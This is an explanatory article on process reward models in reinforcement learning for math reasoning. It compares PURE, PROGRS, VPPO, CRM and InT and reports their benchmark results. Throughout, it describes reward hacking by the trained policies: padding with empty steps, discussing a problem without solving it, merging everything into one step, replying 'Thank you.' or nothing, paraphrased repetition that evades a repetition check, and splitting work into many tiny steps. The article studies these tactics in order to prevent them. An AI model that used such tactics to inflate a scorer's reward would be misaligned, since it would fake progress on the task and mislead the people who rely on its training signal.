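When a PRM chooses among finished solutions, it only scores text that a model has already written. In training, the policy changes its text to raise the score, so it moves towards whatever the PRM overrates. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains a kind of text that the PRM wrongly rates above everything else. This hardly matters when the PRM chooses among eight solutions, because fewer than 1% of such groups contain the text. In training, however, each time the policy writes such text, the high score makes it more likely to do so again, until the text is common. DeepSeek avoided PRMs for R1 because of this kind of reward hacking.

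In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) mostly blame the way training combines step scores. Developers usually rank finished solutions by the lowest step score or the product of the scores, but reinforcement learning adds the scores up. The paper's method, PURE, introduced in April 2025, uses the lowest score in training too.

### The sum and the minimum

Reinforcement learning judges a step by its return, which normally adds up the rewards from that step onwards. If r_t is the PRM's score for step t and the solution has n steps, the usual return is

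G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−t)·r_n

where γ is the discount factor. PURE replaces it with

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if step t comes no later than the worst step, and 0 otherwise

The table applies both rules, without a discount, to invented scores for the 360 problem. Good steps have positive scores and bad steps negative ones.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
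| Rollout D | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Rollout D after two empty steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two empty steps, such as restating the question, raise rollout D's sum above the correct solution's but don't change D's minimum. The last row shows a weakness of using the minimum, which is that a single harmless sentence can score higher than a correct solution because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score.

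In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

With a small T, almost all the weight goes to the worst step. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, rollout D gets −0.6 with or without the empty steps. The correct solution gets 0.84, and two empty steps would raise that to 0.86, so padding still helps a little when no step is clearly bad.

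PURE also penalizes steps that come before the mistake. All three steps of rollout D have a return of −0.6, although the first two are correct. Cheng and colleagues accept this because the earlier steps led the policy to the bad one. But PURE therefore assigns credit less precisely within a rollout than SCRL, which rewards correct answers that precede a failure.

The PURE paper compares the sum and the smooth minimum on a real nine-step rollout that ends in a wrong answer. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. Under the sum, these steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six steps that try to solve the problem all have negative returns. Training would therefore teach the policy to discuss problems without solving them. Under the smooth minimum, all nine returns are negative, and the first incorrect step has the lowest.

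### How quickly training collapsed

The PRM in these experiments did well on the usual tests. Cheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, slightly above the best PRM in that benchmark's comparison. Using it to pick one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

When the same PRM's step scores were summed as the training reward, training collapsed after 25 updates, even in a run where some final answers were also checked. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum step score instead of the sum remained stable for more than 200 updates.

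The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of policies trained with the minimum on about 8,000 problems. In the last column, only a random tenth of the problems had a known answer to check against.

| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
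| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training with the PRM alone did about as well as training with answer checks on every problem, and the combination did better. Training with the PRM also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the updates. The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile because most of it comes from one small test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four tests is 0.6 points. The two other models gained an average of about 3.5 points on those four tests, which is better evidence that the combination helps.

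These scores are from each run's best checkpoint. This makes the runs that used only the PRM look better, because all of them eventually broke down. Someone without a test set would not have known when to stop training.

### What the policies learned to exploit

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of reward hacking.

- **Thinking without solving.** Under the sum, a policy asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40° wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything.
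- **Writing everything as one step.** The training code starts a new step at each blank line. In one version of PURE, it subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts from every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The policy stopped leaving blank lines, so the PRM had only one long step to score. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead solved this problem.
- **Writing nothing useful.** The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the reply empty. The PRM reads from left to right, so when it scores such a line it cannot tell that no solution will follow.

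The last form appeared in every run that relied only on the PRM, even with the minimum. In one run it began at update 270, as the PRM's scores rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Checking a tenth of the answers was enough to prevent it, because an empty reply fails any answer check.

Answer checks did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training with both rewards collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These passed the answer check, and the PRM did not score them low because its training data contained no such text. The team tried counting repetitive solutions as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition measure missed.

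### PROGRS: comparing wrong answers with each other

Several methods from 2026 give the PRM less influence. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, present PROGRS, which lets the PRM distinguish between wrong answers but does not let it raise them as a group. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = outcome advantage + λ · S̃_i

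where λ sets the PRM's influence. For a right answer, S̃_i is the rollout's average step score, reduced if the scores fluctuate a lot between neighbouring steps. For a wrong answer, PROGRS also subtracts the average for all wrong answers in the group.

In one of their examples, a policy has to maximise a fraction in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, although the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument is well organised, so the PRM scores it 0.736. The wrong answers in the group average 0.643, which leaves a bonus of only 0.093.

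This subtraction changes the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise. Subtracting the same number from every rollout would leave the average update unchanged, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. The average of ∇log π over wrong rollouts, weighted by how often they occur, is the gradient of the probability of being wrong, so the subtraction removes a push towards wrong answers. Their comparison fits this explanation. With four rollouts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.1% on MATH-500, while subtracting one average from all rollouts gave 63.8%.

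With eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, so adding the raw PRM scores made the model slightly less accurate than using outcome rewards alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did better than the outcome-only runs on three of six benchmarks, but it scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, where the best outcome-only run scored 66.0%. The comparison does not count the compute used to run the PRM.

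PROGRS doesn't locate errors, so the PRM mistake that matters is a wrong score. The subtraction cancels the effect if the PRM overrates all the wrong answers equally, but if it overrates only one, as in the example with 3/4, that rollout still gets a bonus. This matters most when every rollout fails, because training then reinforces the wrong answers that the PRM scores highest.

### VPPO: using the scores only to find the first mistake

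A PRM can be unreliable at judging how good a step is but still fairly good at finding the first mistake. VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses the PRM only to find that mistake. If a rollout's final answer is wrong, VPPO finds the first step that scores below 0.8 and treats everything before it as correct. Tokens before that step get a value of 0.5, and the rest get 0. If the final answer is right, every token gets 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average from each value.

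Suppose the PRM correctly finds the first mistakes in rollouts A to D, and all steps are equally long. The average value is 0.17, so every correct opening step has an advantage of +0.33 and every other step has −0.17. B and C get credit for factoring 360, and D gets credit for both of its correct steps. But if most rollouts in a group succeed, the average exceeds 0.5 and even correct opening steps get a negative advantage. For the most capable of the three models tested, VPPO replaces these negative values with zero.

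The policy exploited even this limited use of the PRM by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first mistake. On one algebra problem, it wrote 26 steps, while a later version wrote four. VPPO now gives no reward for the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement, so new steps added just before the mistake mostly get no reward.

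The next table shows average accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks. VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO without that division is the fairest baseline.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The gains are small but appear for all three models, and running the PRM makes each update only about 10% slower. The share of AIME problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts was also 2.5 to 6.6 points higher than with GRPO.

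When the PRM misplaces the first mistake, the effect depends on whether it places it too early or too late. On 1,700 *ProcessBench* solutions with wrong answers, the PRM located the first mistake exactly in 63.2% of cases, too early in 25.0%, and too late in 7.3%. It found no mistake in the other 4.5%. *Save the Good Prefix* treats only late detection as harmful, because late detection rewards a wrong step. If the PRM finds no mistake, the rollout gets no reward for its opening. Early detection also does some harm, since correct steps after the false alarm get the same penalty as the real mistake. These rates come from a fixed set of solutions, and a policy in training may learn to make mistakes that the PRM detects late.

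Even with perfect detection, a correct opening may not be worth reinforcing. *Save the Good Prefix* reports that on 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when continuing from the correct part of a failed rollout. However, it got 32 attempts from each such opening, and so many more chances in total. On a much harder set of problems, Yang and colleagues found no benefit. Their model succeeded in 0.07% of attempts from a correct opening and 0.10% from the beginning.

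*Save the Good Prefix* also proves that VPPO can need exponentially fewer samples than training with outcome rewards. The proof considers a problem with H steps, two options at each step and a single correct path. Training with outcome rewards needs at least on the order of 2^H/H samples, while VPPO needs roughly H. But the proof assumes that the PRM never makes a mistake and that a correct opening always lies on the path to the answer.

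### Conditional Reward Modeling: making padding cost something

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the scorer predicts. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps did not. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is

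S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step, so their sum depends only on the predicted chance of a right answer. No reward is positive. If the steps of rollout D have h = 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −2.30, for a total of about −2.41. Padding the rollout with two empty steps, each with h = 0.02, now lowers the total slightly, to −2.45.

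The scorer learns from the Math-Shepherd data to give right answers a high S(T) and wrong answers a low one, and to place the error at the first step labelled bad. This is similar to the recursion of Gan and colleagues with no chance of repair.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Training reward | No answer checks | With answer checks |
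|---|---|---|
| Answer checks alone | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

CRM beat outcome rewards by almost 5 points without checking any answers during the policy's training, although the labels for its scorer depended on known answers. Part of the lead comes from two AIME tests with 30 problems each, and on the other four benchmarks the lead is 2.3 points. With the ordinary PRM, the policy learned to fill its solutions with repeated lines, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With CRM, accuracy kept improving, and the policy used words such as "wait" and "recheck" more often.

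Stable training seems to depend on both the reward formula and the scorer. Training became unstable when the reward was 1 − h(t), which is positive and so rewards extra steps. It also became unstable when the reward was the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores. These versions reached 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 77.8% for CRM.

Zhang and colleagues justify the reward as potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. But without answer checks, CRM has no true reward to shape, and the policy maximises the scorer's prediction. An empty reply would earn almost the maximum if the scorer gave it a low h. The formula does not prevent this, so CRM depends on the scorer giving such replies a high h.

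In CRM, placing an error at the wrong step can greatly reduce the policy's reward. If the scorer gives a correct step h = 0.9, that step loses 2.3, and so do the returns of all the steps before it, because they include later rewards. If the scorer misses a real error, the policy keeps nearly the full reward, unless the scorer raises h at a later step. CRM was also less accurate when its training data had fewer labelled positions. When it chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, its accuracy was 56.6% with all the labelled positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none.

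### InT: replacing the first mistake

All these rewards can mark a step as bad, but they don't show what the policy should have written instead. In Intervention Training (InT), Yang and colleagues give the policy a reference solution and have it write a replacement for the first mistaken step in its own attempt.

For rollout C, which forgets the factor of 3, the replacement step might be "A multiple of 6 also needs b to be at least 1, so there are 3, 2 and 2 choices." The policy then learns to imitate its own correct opening followed by this step, but not the rest of the solution. InT then applies ordinary GRPO training on final answers, so it uses no step rewards and no PRM.

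A replacement enters the training data only if it does not contain the final answer and at least one of 32 continuations from it reaches the right answer. The first condition would rule out "3·2·2 = 12" as a correction for rollout D. Roughly 4,000 very hard problems yielded 1,076 replacements that met both conditions.

The next table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy, in percent, across four olympiad-level and competition tests. On two of them, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

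| Training | Four tests | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Imitation of reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| InT, then GRPO | 34.9 | 28.8 |

InT more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on the training problems but added only 3 points on new ones. When the model was first trained to imitate the reference solutions, it ended up worse on new problems than it was before any training. Yang and colleagues suggest that these solutions differ too much from the model's own writing. A replacement is usually shorter than 200 tokens, while a whole rollout averages nearly 7,000, so InT changes little of what the model would have written.

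If the policy names a step that comes after the real mistake, the opening it imitates contains that mistake. The filter removes many of these cases, because continuations from a false step usually fail. In a test on 235 problems, success after imitation was 7.7% with the filter and 5.1% without it. But a useless replacement can sometimes pass the filter, because the correct opening alone can be enough. On a separate set of 334 hard problems, continuations from that opening alone solved 31 at least once. The reference solution matters more than the filter. When the policy wrote its replacements without seeing it, the success rate of continuations fell from 1.56% to 0.17%.
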